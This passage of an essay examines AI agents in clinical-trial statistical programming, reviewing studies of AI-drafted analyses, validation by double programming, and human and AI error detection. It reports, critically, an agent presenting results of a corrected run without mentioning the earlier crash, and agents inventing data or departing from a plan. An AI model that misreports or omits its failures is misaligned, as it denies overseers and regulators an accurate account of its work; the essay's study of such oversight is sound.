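Rothe and colleagues measured the accuracy of an earlier version of the tool, which stopped for approval only twice. Nine experienced programmers used it in 329 attempts to recreate outputs from nine completed studies, and scored the results by how closely their statistics matched the existing validated outputs. In 55 attempts (one in six), the code produced nothing they could score, and the accuracy results exclude these attempts. Accuracy was highest for listings, then graphs, then tables. It rose with each round of corrections, but the paper gives the medians only in a chart.

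That rise probably overstates how well the tool would do on a new study. After each attempt, the programmers compared their result with the validated output, so they knew what was still wrong. A new study has no validated output to consult, so the first round better indicates what a validating programmer would receive. A second measure in the paper, the total score, is even easier to do well on. Half its weight goes to whether the code runs and produces an output, so a table full of wrong numbers still scores 50%.

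The time savings are also smaller once validation and checking are counted. Drafting a table with AI took 0.9 hours on average, 59% less than the 2.2 hours the programmers estimated they would have needed without it. The measurement ended when the tool delivered its code, before anyone ran or checked it. If a human validator also needs 2.2 hours to program the table, the pair's total falls from 4.4 hours to 3.1, a saving of 30%, and the primary programmer's checking reduces that saving further.

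The AI's performance depends heavily on its instructions. In *Why we still need {admiral} in an age of AI*, Dickinson (2026) reports a test in which coding agents built ADSL, ADAE and the datasets for vital signs and laboratory results. Agents with written guidance on admiral, pharmaverse's R package for ADaM, passed 88–100% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 17–59% for agents without it. Dickinson does not name the model or give the criteria for a pass, and pharmaverse has an interest in the result. Some of the failures may therefore be departures from pharmaverse's conventions rather than wrong values.

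The individual errors are more informative than the rates. Some agents without guidance invented data instead of reading the reference datasets. One wrote its own routine for converting dates and got unusual cases wrong. Others chose a function that, according to Dickinson, dropped unmatched records without a warning, so the program ran normally but produced a dataset with the wrong number of rows.

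In a PharmaSUG abstract, Rostislav Markov of Amazon reports a similar effect with SDTM. An AI rewrote eight functions from a system already in use, and Markov scored the new versions against the originals. Correctness was 20% with loose prompts and 84% with detailed specifications of the required behaviour. It reached 90% when the AI also received the project's conventions and tests. Markov concludes that the quality of the specification matters more than the sophistication of the model, but the abstract doesn't mention a comparison between models or name the one he used.

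*Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) reports higher figures for plain data preparation outside clinical trials. Five models wrote Python and R code to clean the activity logs of an international skills test. After minimal manual correction, most of the results matched a human's reference on more than 99% of the data. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did slightly worse because of small differences in timestamps. These differences were harmless in this study, but similar ones in a trial's treatment dates might not be.

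Some tests check only that the code runs. Gupta and Tesfaye (2026), in *Evaluation of Azure OpenAI ChatGPT API as Code Assistance Tools*, gave GPT-4o six simple tasks in SAS, R and Python at the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, and the code ran in all 18 cases. The data were invented, and there was no trial specification to check the programs against. For the survival-analysis task, the paper prints the code for summarising age again. This is probably a mistake in preparing the paper, but code that answered the wrong question in this way would also have run without an error.

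Code from earlier models often failed to run. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B on 207 SAS tasks, most of them solvable in under ten lines. Expert raters awarded 94% of the available points for the quality of the code as written, 61% for running without errors and 52% for the output. These figures are out of date because current agents run their own code and repair most crashes, so the errors that matter now are those that don't cause a crash.

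### The same error in repeated runs

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes such errors in the most detail. Researchers in London gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the public data from an earlier study that followed 7,802 eyes with a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. They asked it to analyse the time until certain events, such as vision improving to 70 letters on a standard eye chart.

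In nine runs, the agent wrote its own analysis plan from a short description of the outcomes and then carried it out. In nine others, the researchers supplied the plan. Each set of nine consisted of three runs in each of three modes: Chat, Code and the more autonomous Cowork. Seventeen of the 18 analyses finished, and the researchers compared them with the results of the original study's program. (Nine further runs only proposed research questions.)

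All nine of the agent's plans chose suitable methods, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which gives the share of patients who have had an event by a certain time, and Cox regression, which expresses how much a factor raises or lowers the rate of the event as a hazard ratio. The programs were less reliable. In all six Chat and Code runs that followed the agent's own plan, the first analysis included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 because the code used a strict inequality in an eligibility rule, which excluded eyes exactly on the boundary. One of the three Cowork runs ended with the same wrong number.

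The main result, the median time to reach 70 letters, was 2.03 or 2.04 years across the runs, whether or not the 184 eyes were missing. A validating programmer who compared only the medians, with a small tolerance for rounding, could have passed the analysis, but comparing the number of eyes would have exposed the error.

The nine runs with the agent's own plans form nine pairs of runs in the same mode. Both runs have the same wrong number of eyes in six pairs, different numbers in two, and the right number in one. If a company had used one run in each pair to validate the other, it would have missed the error in six of the eight pairs that contained it. The agent usually applied the same default where the plan left the boundary open, much as Mehta's models repeated their failures in software repairs. A human analyst may also choose the wrong side of the boundary, but is less likely to do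 so every time the AI does.

A good plan did not guarantee a good program either. One of the two best plans treated vision as a number, in steps of five letters, but its script treated vision as a set of categories and crashed. The agent reported the results of a corrected run without mentioning the crash. The other plan explicitly left the number of injections out of the Cox regression. Its program included it, which gave a hazard ratio of 1.33 for vision at the start of treatment, compared with 1.43 in the original analysis. The least specific plan led to the right number of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.43. Nine plans are too few to show that planning is useless, but approving a plan does not replace checking the program.

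When the researchers supplied the plan, seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes, but a different error appeared. The agent kept including the number of injections in the regression, although the plan excluded it and explained why. Four hazard ratios fell between 1.22 and 1.26, and the other four were close to the correct value. With some luck, a second run could have revealed this problem. Rerunning the AI is thus an easy way to find unstable results, but a result that stays the same across runs can still be wrong.

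Two runs ended in errors that could mislead a doctor. In one, the agent reported that the drug aflibercept was better at bringing vision up to 70 letters, although the original study had found no such difference. In the other, the agent reported that patients who started with better vision kept good vision for a shorter time. Its program had split the follow-up into 83,088 intervals instead of 35,949, and it presented the backward result as a paradox.

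The study tested one model on one dataset that people had already cleaned, and a newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The original analysis also had flaws. It ignored the grouping of data by patient, and some of its variables violated an assumption of Cox regression. The agent copied the first flaw and did not test for the second until the researchers asked for diagnostic checks, which it then performed in 17 of 18 runs.

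### What the human's program catches

None of these studies paired the AI with a blind human validator and counted the errors that the human caught. The likely results follow from how comparison works:

| Error in the AI's work | What a human's blind program would show |
|---|---|
| Misread rule, such as including a variable that the plan excludes | A mismatch in the hazard ratio, if the human follows the plan |
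| Wrong population, such as the 184 missing eyes | A mismatch in the number of participants, but perhaps none in the median |
| Invented convention, such as a homemade way of converting dates | A mismatch, if the trial contains a date on which the two methods differ |
| Records lost without a warning | A mismatch in the number of rows |
| Missing rule in the specification, such as the treatment of zero doses | A match, if the human fills the gap in the same way |
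| Unsuitable method in the plan | A match, because both programs follow the plan |
| False statement about a correct table | Nothing, because the comparison covers only data and tables |

Invented conventions should be among the easier errors to catch, because a human is unlikely to invent the same ones. In an abstract in the PharmaSUG programme, Li and Shen write that AI made up CDISC variables, among other things, when they used it to convert trial specifications. A comparison routine would report such a variable as a column that appears in only one dataset.

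Boundary rules are harder because people also easily confuse "more than 30 days" with "at least 30 days", and the two programs give different results only if a participant falls exactly on day 30.

### The case for and against this order

Supporters can point out that the human check comes last, so if the validating programmer has reprogrammed the whole output, a person has calculated every value before the company releases it. The AI also takes on the job with the most rework. The primary program changes whenever new data arrive or the specification changes, and an AI can redraft it within minutes.

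Neither argument shows that this order catches more errors, since a blind comparison misses the same errors in either order. If the roles were reversed, a person would still calculate every value, only earlier, and the AI might save a similar amount of drafting time by writing the validating program.

The difference is that the company submits a program that an AI drafted, and the AI's values are the ones that count, which increases what FDA calls model influence. A regulator may ask months later why a program excluded a certain participant, and someone has to be able to answer. Participants in a discussion of R concluded that programs must be understandable to their authors, colleagues and regulators, according to notes on the website of Japan's drug regulator, PMDA. AI-written code can meet that standard only if the person responsible can read it well.

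That condition is not easy to meet. Ehmann and Offenbecker want AI to help programmers with little or no experience of R to produce R code, and Rothe and colleagues mention that the packages their tool uses are new to some of their programmers. Both papers rely on human oversight, but a person who could not have written a program is poorly placed to find a subtle fault in it. Ehmann and Offenbecker acknowledge that junior programmers may need extra supervision. Rothe and colleagues see a benefit in this, because inspecting the drafts teaches people R. Programmers may learn R this way over a year, but that does little for the first submission.

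Dickinson's better answer is to have the AI build its program from the documented functions of a fixed version of admiral. Much of the logic is then code that people wrote and tested, and a reviewer can look it up. But if the validating programmer uses the same package, any faults in it can affect both programs. A company could avoid this by having the human write the second program in SAS, or in R without admiral.

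Once the two outputs match, a company could submit the human's program instead of the AI's. This would remove the objection that no person wrote the submitted code, but the human's program would need the documentation and upkeep of a primary program. In effect, the human would become the primary analyst and the AI the validator.

This order is easiest to defend when the primary programmer is fluent in the language and the validating programmer writes a full program without AI. That is also the most expensive way to do it. If a company saves money by having the validator only read the AI's code, an error like the 184 missing eyes goes undetected unless the validator notices a single missing equals sign.

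## A human writes the primary analysis and an AI validates it

A person writes the program whose results go to the regulator, and an AI writes a second program from the same specification. This arrangement is attractive mainly because it could save programming effort. Yan and Zhang, of the drug company Merck, quote an estimate that validation takes 30–50% of all programming effort in clinical trials, and they give the most detailed published account of how an AI could take over much of it. They present the work as their own and not as company policy, so it is not evidence of how Merck validates its trials.

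### From specification to validating program

In their framework, Anthropic's Claude receives the specification and the SDTM data. Access controls prevent Claude from seeing the primary program, its logs or its output, so the validation is blind.

Claude can learn the trial's rules only from the specification, so the process begins with a readiness check. This checks whether the specification states its derivation rules explicitly, names each variable's SDTM source, covers unusual cases, describes each variable's format, and defines the population flags, visits and times. A specification that fails goes back to its author. *Enhancing ADaM Specification Validation and Generation of SAS Codes Using LLM* (Tatikonda, Nakaya and Kongara, 2026) describes a similar check at the drug company Takeda.

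A router then sets how much of the work Claude does. It starts with the type of dataset, because participant-level data, repeated measurements, adverse events and time-to-event data each have their own instructions. For repeated measurements, for example, the program must confirm that the baseline value equals the value measured at the baseline visit. The router also rates every variable as standard, complex or custom (specific to the study). If most variables are standard and few rules are unclear, Claude writes the whole program. Harder datasets get closer human review, and the hardest can go to a human validator. A last step can override the router's assignment when the risk is high.

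Claude must produce a derivation plan, which Yan and Zhang call a trace tree, before it writes any code. For each variable, the plan lists the passage in the specification, the source data, the logic, the unusual cases and the tests that the result must pass. Under the prompt, Claude must not invent rules, must flag every point the specification doesn't cover, and must then stop and wait.

A human validating programmer reads the plan, corrects it and answers the open questions. Claude writes the code from the approved plan, with comments that refer to it. Finally, a comparison routine checks the output record by record, and automatic tests flag impossible results, such as a treatment that ends before it begins.

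A plan is easier to review than code because the reviewer doesn't have to work out what the programmer meant. But Yan and Zhang acknowledge that the plan contains only Claude's stated reasoning, which the program may not follow. The plan therefore can't replace the comparison.

### The safety population flag

The variable SAFFL marks the participants who belong in the safety tables, usually everyone who received at least one dose. In the plan that Yan and Zhang print, a participant gets a Y if the exposure dataset EX contains at least one record for them. The one question Claude flagged was whether a record with a missing date counts. The plan also includes a test that everyone with a Y has a treatment start date.

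Suppose a participant's only exposure record has no date. If the validating programmer decides the record counts, the program sets the flag to Y but leaves the start date blank, so the test fails and someone has to investigate. If the record doesn't count, the participant drops out of the safety tables. The specification supports neither answer over the other, and the human primary programmer may have chosen one without noticing there was a choice. Claude's question is useful even before anyone compares outputs, because a statistician can answer it in the specification.

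Claude did not flag zero doses. The printed rule counts exposure records whatever the dose, so someone assigned to the active drug whose only record shows a dose of zero would enter the safety population without having taken the drug. The plan for the treatment start date has the same gap. It takes the earliest date in EX, which gives 3 March instead of 10 March in the earlier example, and flags only incomplete dates. The automatic test would not catch this error because the zero-dose record has a valid date.

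The reviewer can still add the condition but, as in a code review, has to notice that the plan omits it. If the reviewer doesn't, and the human primary programmer also forgot the condition, the outputs match despite the omission.

### The test on the pilot trial

Yan and Zhang tested the framework on the public CDISC pilot study, a trial of xanomeline in Alzheimer's disease with 254 participants, not counting 52 who failed screening. Claude wrote Python programs for five analysis datasets with 51,294 records in total, and Yan and Zhang compared the results with the study's validated datasets.

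| Dataset | Records | Variables compared | Mean match | Lowest match | Unclear rules flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADSL (participants) | 254 | 27 | 99.6% | 93.7% | 6 |
| ADAE (adverse events) | 1,191 | 10 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 2 |
| ADTTE (time to event) | 254 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| ADLBC (laboratory results) | 37,132 | 5 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 0 |
| ADADAS (cognitive scores) | 12,463 | 6 | 97.1% | 90.9% | 2 |

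Most variables matched perfectly, which raises the means and obscures the mismatches in the others. In ADADAS, the visit number differed in about 1,130 records, or one in eleven. In ADLBC, about 1,410 results had a different flag for whether the value was low, normal or high.

The visit numbers matter most. Participants rarely come on exactly the planned day, so a specification assigns a range of days to each planned visit. If two programs assign the same score to different visits, their average scores at each visit can differ. Another ADADAS variable, which marks the records included in the analysis, differed in about 930 records. Because these are efficacy data, such errors could alter the drug's estimated benefit.

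In ADSL, 16 baseline weights differed, but only seven body mass index values did, although body mass index is calculated from weight. Rounding presumably hid the smaller differences. A company that compared only body mass index would have missed more than half of the wrong weights.

The router had sent every dataset except ADSL to full AI generation, including ADADAS. Yan and Zhang concede that its thresholds need adjusting. The router also assigned ADTTE, the time-to-event dataset, the lightest human review because all 22 of its variables counted as standard. In the PHUSE grid, however, Finnemeyer and Phares rate time-to-event data as highly prone to programming errors. The perfect match supports that level of review for this trial, but the comparison covered six variables for a single endpoint.

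The process took about 84 minutes, of which 46 were human review. People familiar with the pilot data estimated that a human validator would need three to five days. The saving is probably large, but its size is uncertain. Yan and Zhang mention another 10 to 15 minutes for difficult variables, but in their conclusion they put the total at about one day without explaining the difference. Even at one day, the process would save 67–80% of the validator's time. None of these figures includes building the framework or settling mismatches with a primary programmer.

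The 46 minutes may also have been too short for a good review. The plans covered 138 variables, which leaves an average of 20 seconds for each, including the time spent on the open questions. A reviewer could approve a simple rule that quickly but would have very little time to notice that a rule was missing.

### Agreement with finished data

The framework's diagram shows one instance of Claude writing the primary program and a separate instance validating it. The test used only the validating instance, comparing its output with existing datasets. This is closer to pairing a human primary programmer with an AI validator, except that the primary work was already finished and validated.

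Yan and Zhang seeded no errors in those datasets, so they measured agreement rather than error detection. Treating the reference as correct sets *a*, *w* and *s* to zero in the earlier model and leaves only *b*, the validating program's error rate. The test therefore could not measure *s*, the shared errors. Eleven of the 54 variables compared had at least one difference, so about 20% of Claude's derivations were wrong when judged against the reference, compared with 3% in the invented example. Some differences were trivial, such as different capitalisation in three reasons for leaving the trial.

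Their abstract in PharmaSUG's programme goes much further, describing use in several Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials with "full discrepancy detection capability". The paper contains no results from those trials and recommends formal pilots across several studies before anyone draws conclusions about routine use.

The choice of data may also have helped Claude. The pilot study is public, and pharmaverse, among others, publishes programs that derive the same datasets from it, so both the answers and the code may have been in the model's training data. Yan and Zhang do not report a check for this. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, the eye-disease study, did test for memorization. The 1,130 different visit numbers suggest that Claude was not just copying the pilot datasets from memory, but it could still have picked up their conventions, an advantage it would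 not have with a confidential new trial.

The pilot study is dated, small and poorly suited to testing AI-assisted work, according to R Consortium's *R Submissions Working Group*. *R Submission Pilot 7* describes the consortium's plan to publish modern synthetic trial data as a benchmark. At the PHUSE session that Busa reports, 13 of 48 respondents named shared test datasets as an industry priority.

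Claude planned 138 variables, but Yan and Zhang report comparisons for only 54 and do not say how they chose them. One program took its rule for grouping small trial sites from the reference data, so a match on that variable would be no evidence of skill.

### Were the mismatches flagged in advance?

Yan and Zhang conclude that the remaining mismatches all came from unclear rules that the plans had flagged before Claude wrote any code. This is their most important claim because, if it were true, human reviewers could concentrate on the flagged variables and spend little time on the rest.

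Their figures contradict it. They list no unclear rules for the laboratory dataset, where about 1,410 flags differed. They attribute these differences to one side using N, H and L and the other using NORMAL, HIGH and LOW. But a consistent difference in coding would affect nearly every record, and only one in 26 differed. Either the reference mixes the two conventions or something else went wrong.

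The visit numbers are doubtful too. Yan and Zhang write that the specification assigns visits to time windows differently from their initial interpretation. That sounds like a misreading of an existing rule, and if so, the human who approved the plan probably also missed it. The paper names only seven of the eleven variables with differences, so readers can't check the explanation for the other four.

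The eleven flagged questions are still a benefit. One was how small a trial site must be before the analysis pools it with others, and no programmer could have worked out the intended threshold from the specification. But the reviewer still needs to give unflagged variables the same attention.

Yan and Zhang name several other limits. They used one model and one trial, with standard datasets and no integrated summaries across studies. Four of the five specifications met five of the six readiness criteria, and they expect many real specifications to score lower. No statistician took part in the study. They also regard the human validating programmer as the only independent reviewer in their design, because two instances of Claude would share some errors. Shared errors are less of a concern when a human writes the primary program, which is a good reason to use the framework that way instead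 of as they designed it.

### Other trials of AI as a second analyst

An earlier trial illustrates how easily a test of agreement can overstate the AI's ability. *Comparison of Generative AI and Manual Data Programming* (2025), an abstract in the health-economics journal *Value in Health*, tested whether ChatGPT-4 could reproduce the manual programming of a study on lupus and lost productivity. Of 75 tasks, 58 needed no revision, 14 came out right after fewer than ten changes to the prompt, and three needed human intervention, including one to calculate a standard score for a patient's other illnesses.

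Only the 58 count for validation. The researchers already had the manual result, so they could revise the prompt until the AI's result was accurate. A company that did the same in a live trial would be steering the validating program towards the primary one, including any errors in it. The AI's first answer is the one to compare, even though it will produce more mismatches.

We can also use the eye-disease study to test this arrangement by treating the original human analysis as the primary one and each of Claude's runs as a validation. Claude wrote its own analysis plan in nine runs. Seven of the nine had the wrong number of eyes, which would have caused a false alarm. Five of the nine gave a hazard ratio of 1.075 for vision at the start of treatment, while the original analysis gave 1.43. A comparison routine would have reported a mismatch even though both numbers are correct. Claude's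 ratio was per letter on the eye chart and the original was per five letters, and 1.075 to the fifth power is about 1.44.

Claude's runs also repeated the human analysts' failure to group the data by patient, according to *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, although Claude had not seen the original code. So the AI validator would have flagged correct results and agreed with the human on a mistake. Double programming is not designed to catch mistakes of method like this one, and one study cannot show how often people and an AI make the same error without copying.

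Tests in health economics come closer to measuring how well an AI detects errors. Drug companies build spreadsheet models of a treatment's costs and benefits for the bodies that decide whether to pay for it. *Can a Model Validator Agent Expedite Your Submissions to HTA Bodies* describes a test in which an AI agent found 23 of 24 deliberately planted errors. The agent caught errors that appear only when someone changes the inputs and recalculates, such as a probability that rises above one for a certain subgroup. A full check took three to four hours, compared with three to four days by hand.

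*Off-the-Shelf LLM, Human Expert, or Purpose-Built Agent* also counted false alarms. Within a fixed time, an agent built for the job found nine of ten logic errors that required recalculation, human experts found five, and an ordinary language model found two. The agent's reports were correct 85% of the time, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. The human experts were short of time, as they often are in practice, and might have found more with another day. The large gap between the two AI systems still suggests that the tools around a model matter a great deal. A third abstract, *Automated Quality Control of Health Economic Excel Models*, compares an agent with independent human checks of four industry models and reports that the agent detected all the major and moderate problems. However, a human report is a weaker standard than errors planted in advance.

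These agents inspected an existing model and recalculated it, whereas a validating program produces its own values from the specification. Their detection rates therefore do not apply to double programming. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) used injected discrepancies to test PROVE, a system that checks tables from cancer trials, and the same caution applies to those results.

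Seeding errors also takes more care in a blind comparison than in a review. Suppose a researcher changes a hundred values at random in a validated dataset and compares it with Claude's output. The comparison will expose each changed value unless Claude produced the same wrong value, which is very unlikely. The detection rate would be close to 100% but would reveal little about how well the comparison catches real mistakes. The researcher needs to seed errors that human programmers make, such as forgetting the dose condition, because an AI might make them too.

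Companies already have errors from earlier studies that they could use to test an AI validator. A validation tracker of the kind Randall and Coar recommend records the errors that human validators found. If a company also kept the faulty versions of the primary datasets, it could run an AI validator on those studies and count how many of the errors the comparison exposes. The result would still somewhat overstate the AI's performance, because the tracker cannot include errors that both human programmers made.

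### The worth of a match and the cost of a false alarm

The strongest reason to have the AI validate is that a person then writes the submitted program and can explain it. Nobody has to maintain the AI's program for years or explain it line by line to an agency reviewer.

The second program is also cheap. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a study outside drug development, ran 153 AI agents on a question that 164 human teams had already analysed. The agents cost $1,558 in total, about ten dollars each. At that price, a company could validate outputs that now get only a quick review, and repeat the validation whenever new data arrive.

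A team could also make its validators more varied by adding a second one from another AI company. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes a system whose validator comes from a different provider than the model it checks. The validator reviews a database query and its result. It can require one correction but cannot supply a replacement number, and if the corrected version also fails, the system gives no answer.

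An extra AI validator could also work from the SAP instead of the specification. It could then expose mistakes in the specification, such as writing 3 days instead of 30 in the earlier example, that two programs written from the specification would share. SAS, the company behind the programming language, and the testing company SGS are developing an agent that reviews code against the SAP. Writing a whole program from the SAP would cause more false alarms, because the SAP leaves out many details. It therefore makes more sense to add such a validator than to replace the one that works from the specification.

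In *Trust but Verify*, Black (2026), a programmer at the drug company Neurocrine, uses an AI in a more limited way. He compares ChatGPT to a very smart intern and does not accept it as a validator, but he has it invent test cases and datasets that might break his SAS macros (reusable pieces of code). The same method could strengthen double programming. An AI could invent participants with unusual dates that don't appear in the trial's data, and the programmers could run both programs on them.

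This order produces many mismatches caused by AI errors. In the invented example, the human was right in 27 of the 44 mismatches with the AI. If the AI erred as often as Claude did in the pilot test, and the human and the AI still shared three errors, there would be about 220 mismatches, and the human would be right in roughly 200. Resolving them would take less work than the raw counts suggest, because better prompts would remove the differences in capitalisation and coding, and one misread rule can explain a thousand mismatched records. But a programmer who finds that the AI was wrong in nine out of ten mismatches may stop looking carefully at the tenth.

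Too much trust in a match is harder to notice than a false alarm. In the invented example, 2% of the human's results are wrong before validation, compared with 0.3% of the results that match the AI's. If the human and the AI shared ten errors instead of three, the second figure would be 1%. Since nobody knows how many errors human and AI programmers really share, a company can't tell how much a match reduces the risk of error.

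Yan and Zhang recommend running the AI alongside ordinary human validation at first, starting with simple datasets. This costs more than either method alone, but it would supply the missing number if the company recorded whether the human validator, the AI, or both exposed each error in the primary program. The company could then see which errors it would miss if it dropped the human program and which it has been missing without the AI.

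## Reviewing the analysis instead of programming it again

A person validating an AI's work, or an AI validating a person's, can review the primary program or its tables instead of writing a second program. This costs less, but its value depends on how many of the primary programmer's errors the reviewer notices.

To do as well as the blind comparison in the invented example, a human reviewer would have to find 90% of the AI's errors, and an AI reviewer would have to find 85% of the human's. If the two programmers had made ten of the same errors instead of three, 67% would be enough for the human reviewer and 50% for the AI. Researchers have measured such detection rates several times by planting errors for reviewers to find, but seldom on trial data.

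### What reading can find

Reading the code and writing a second program expose different errors:

| Error | Reading the code | Writing a second program |
|---|---|---|
| Missing dose condition that the specification requires | Visible if the reviewer checks each rule against the code | A mismatch, unless both programs lack the condition |
| Participants lost when two datasets are joined | Easy to miss without running the code | A mismatch in the number of rows |
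| Wrong number typed into the finished table | Not visible in the code | A mismatch, but only if the comparison covers the finished table |
| Line that works today but will fail on next month's data | Visible to an experienced reader | A match |
| Unsuitable method in the SAP | Visible to a statistician | A match, because both programs follow the plan |

Omissions are hard to find by reading because no line looks wrong. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for 100 errors planted in ten papers. All the systems had trouble with omissions, and seven errors were missed by every system. People also tend to miss omissions. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language accounts of AI analyses, warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus for the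 best reviews. The participants noticed faulty logic more often than missing steps. In one task the AI was supposed to add variables that help predict sales, and no participant named a variable that the AI had left out.

A reviewer also has to know what the code should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short Python functions with one planted bug each. The reviewers found all the textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years. When the bug broke a convention of the function's field, for example by using a fixed 365-day year to divide an insurance premium, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. Each test used only five functions, so the rates are imprecise, but a reviewer of trial programs needs the specification along with the code.

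An AI's overall verdict on an analysis can be even less informative. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes seven copies of a finished project, each with a different planted error. AI graders gave the original an average of 95%. Only one error lowered the average substantially. The copy that used random numbers and described them as downloaded data averaged 14%, although one grader still gave it full marks. Another copy described an adjustment that it did not make, much like a trial program that departs from its SAP. These marks are not detection rates, because a grader may notice a fault and deduct little for it, but a company that passed programs on such a score would still have accepted the copy with the missing adjustment.

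AI reviewers that can run the code sometimes find what people overlook. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 review 72 statistical projects by graduate students, and compared the results with instructor-checked reviews by other students. Each agent raised only about a third of the weaknesses in the human reviews. But the agents also reported programs that ran without errors and calculated the wrong thing. Some had read the data in reverse order or dropped observations, and others had tested a model on simulated data instead of real data. The student reviewers were better at noticing conclusions that didn't follow from the results. Lee and colleagues individually verified only selected cases, so some of the agents' other findings may be false alarms.

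Instructions changed what the agents looked for. In 13 of 16 projects from one semester, an agent with a checklist pointed out that the students had not compared their model with simpler ones. The agent without a checklist never mentioned this but was better at finding coding errors. A company could therefore run an AI review twice, once with a list of known problems, such as zero doses, and once without.

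### PROVE

PROVE, the checking system for cancer-trial tables, recalculates values without a second program. Its developers, at Daiichi Sankyo and Bristol Myers Squibb, wrote fixed rules for how the numbers in a set of tables must relate. For example, a percentage must equal its count divided by the number of participants, and no side effect can affect more participants than the broader category that contains it. In a survival analysis, the number of participants who had the event and the number who did not must add up to the total.

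To apply a rule, the software has to identify what each number means, but the labels vary from study to study. Suppose a rule applies to a row called "Any treatment-emergent adverse event", but in the table that row is called "Participants with an event that began on treatment". A language model proposes that the two labels mean the same thing. PROVE then links each cell in that row to the concept, to its treatment arm and to related cells in other tables.

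An ordinary program, not the language model, does the arithmetic that determines whether a number is right. It reports the value found, the value expected and the location of the cell, so that a person can check the finding. A company can also switch the language model off.

The developers tested PROVE on ten simulated reporting packages from a lung-cancer trial. For each package, they generated the raw data, derived the SDTM and ADaM datasets, and produced the tables. They then made a second version of each with 15 randomly chosen errors. When the packages used the labels the rules were written for, PROVE found every planted error and raised no false alarms, with or without the language model.

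They also tested it on reworded labels, with these average results:

| Method | Share of planted errors found (recall) | Share of reports that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| PROVE, exact match of labels | 0.527 | 0.986 |
| PROVE, similar spelling (fuzzy match) | 0.588 | 0.988 |
| PROVE, language model (ChatGPT 5.2) | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Biostatisticians, by hand | 0.467 | 0.526 |

A fourth version of PROVE, which compared numerical representations of the labels' meaning, did no better than exact matching. All versions used the same arithmetic, so without the language model, PROVE probably missed errors because it didn't recognise a label and never ran the check. With the language model, it missed one error in the ten packages.

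For the human baseline, seven biostatisticians each reviewed one package without AI. They had the datasets as well as the tables and could run their own checks in R or SAS. Each found between 20% and 67% of the planted errors. According to *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, they often missed errors that required recalculating a value or comparing several rows or tables. On average, almost half of the problems they reported were not planted errors.

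This comparison favours the software. The reviewers had to spend at least 15 minutes and could spend up to an hour on a full set of cancer-trial results, which is very little time. They also often marked a suspicious cell near the altered one. If a reviewer noticed that two numbers conflicted but marked the wrong one, this was scored as both a miss and a false alarm.

Most importantly, PROVE had a rule for every class of planted error, so its recall of 0.993 measures how well it finds the kinds of errors its developers anticipated. Nobody knows what share of real errors are of those kinds. The developers suggest using companies' old validation records to find out.

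The planted errors were changes to individual results in finished tables, which made those results conflict with others. A programming error, however, often changes all the related numbers together. In the zero-dose example, the wrong start date in ADSL adds the headache to the listing and to every table of on-treatment events. The totals still add up, so PROVE doesn't flag the error. Finding it requires recalculating from the dosing record.

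PROVE is still useful alongside double programming, whether a human or an AI is the primary programmer. Its paper cites published corrections to documents for FDA's cancer-drug advisory committee from 2023 and 2024, which show that arithmetic and denominator errors reach final documents. Even with exact matching and unfamiliar labels, the fixed rules found slightly more of the planted errors than the biostatisticians did and raised hardly any false alarms.

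### How many errors people find in code

The biostatisticians did not know of any AI involvement in the tables, but other experiments test people who supervise an AI directly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the requirements, edit the code and run it on their own examples.

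They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A validator is in a similar position when a program's log is clean and its table looks plausible. At a detection rate of 39%, about 18 of the AI's 30 errors in the invented example would go undetected, versus three after a blind comparison. Experienced trial programmers might do better. The seven participants who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Even at 57%, about 13 errors would remain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

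An AI assistant does not necessarily help a human reviewer. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had up to seven hours to reproduce results from a published social-science study, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further analyses. The errors were real, such as incorrectly merged datasets and wrong sample restrictions, which also occur in clinical trial programming.

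Teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant found 0.74, and teams that had to leave the work to ChatGPT found 0.23. The experiment took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the last figure is out of date. The gap between the first two groups is more troubling because the assisted teams could read all the code themselves.

An earlier experiment suggests one reason for the gap. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs with planted faults, sometimes with the help of a review by GPT-4. The developers found a median of 50% of the faults with or without it. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the faults on average, so the developers who received one added little. They tended to focus on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned. They also saved no time, even when the review listed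 every planted fault. Today's models would write better reviews, but reviewers who check only the lines an AI mentions will still miss the faults it overlooks.

Given these results, human review alone is a weak check on an AI's primary analysis. A company that can afford only a human review can also have an AI, preferably a model from a different developer, write a second program, which costs little, and compare the two programs' values.

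### Do reviewers trust AI too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Two recent experiments found no sign that people are more lenient with code they believe an AI helped to write. We would expect that leniency if the bias came from a special faith in AI.

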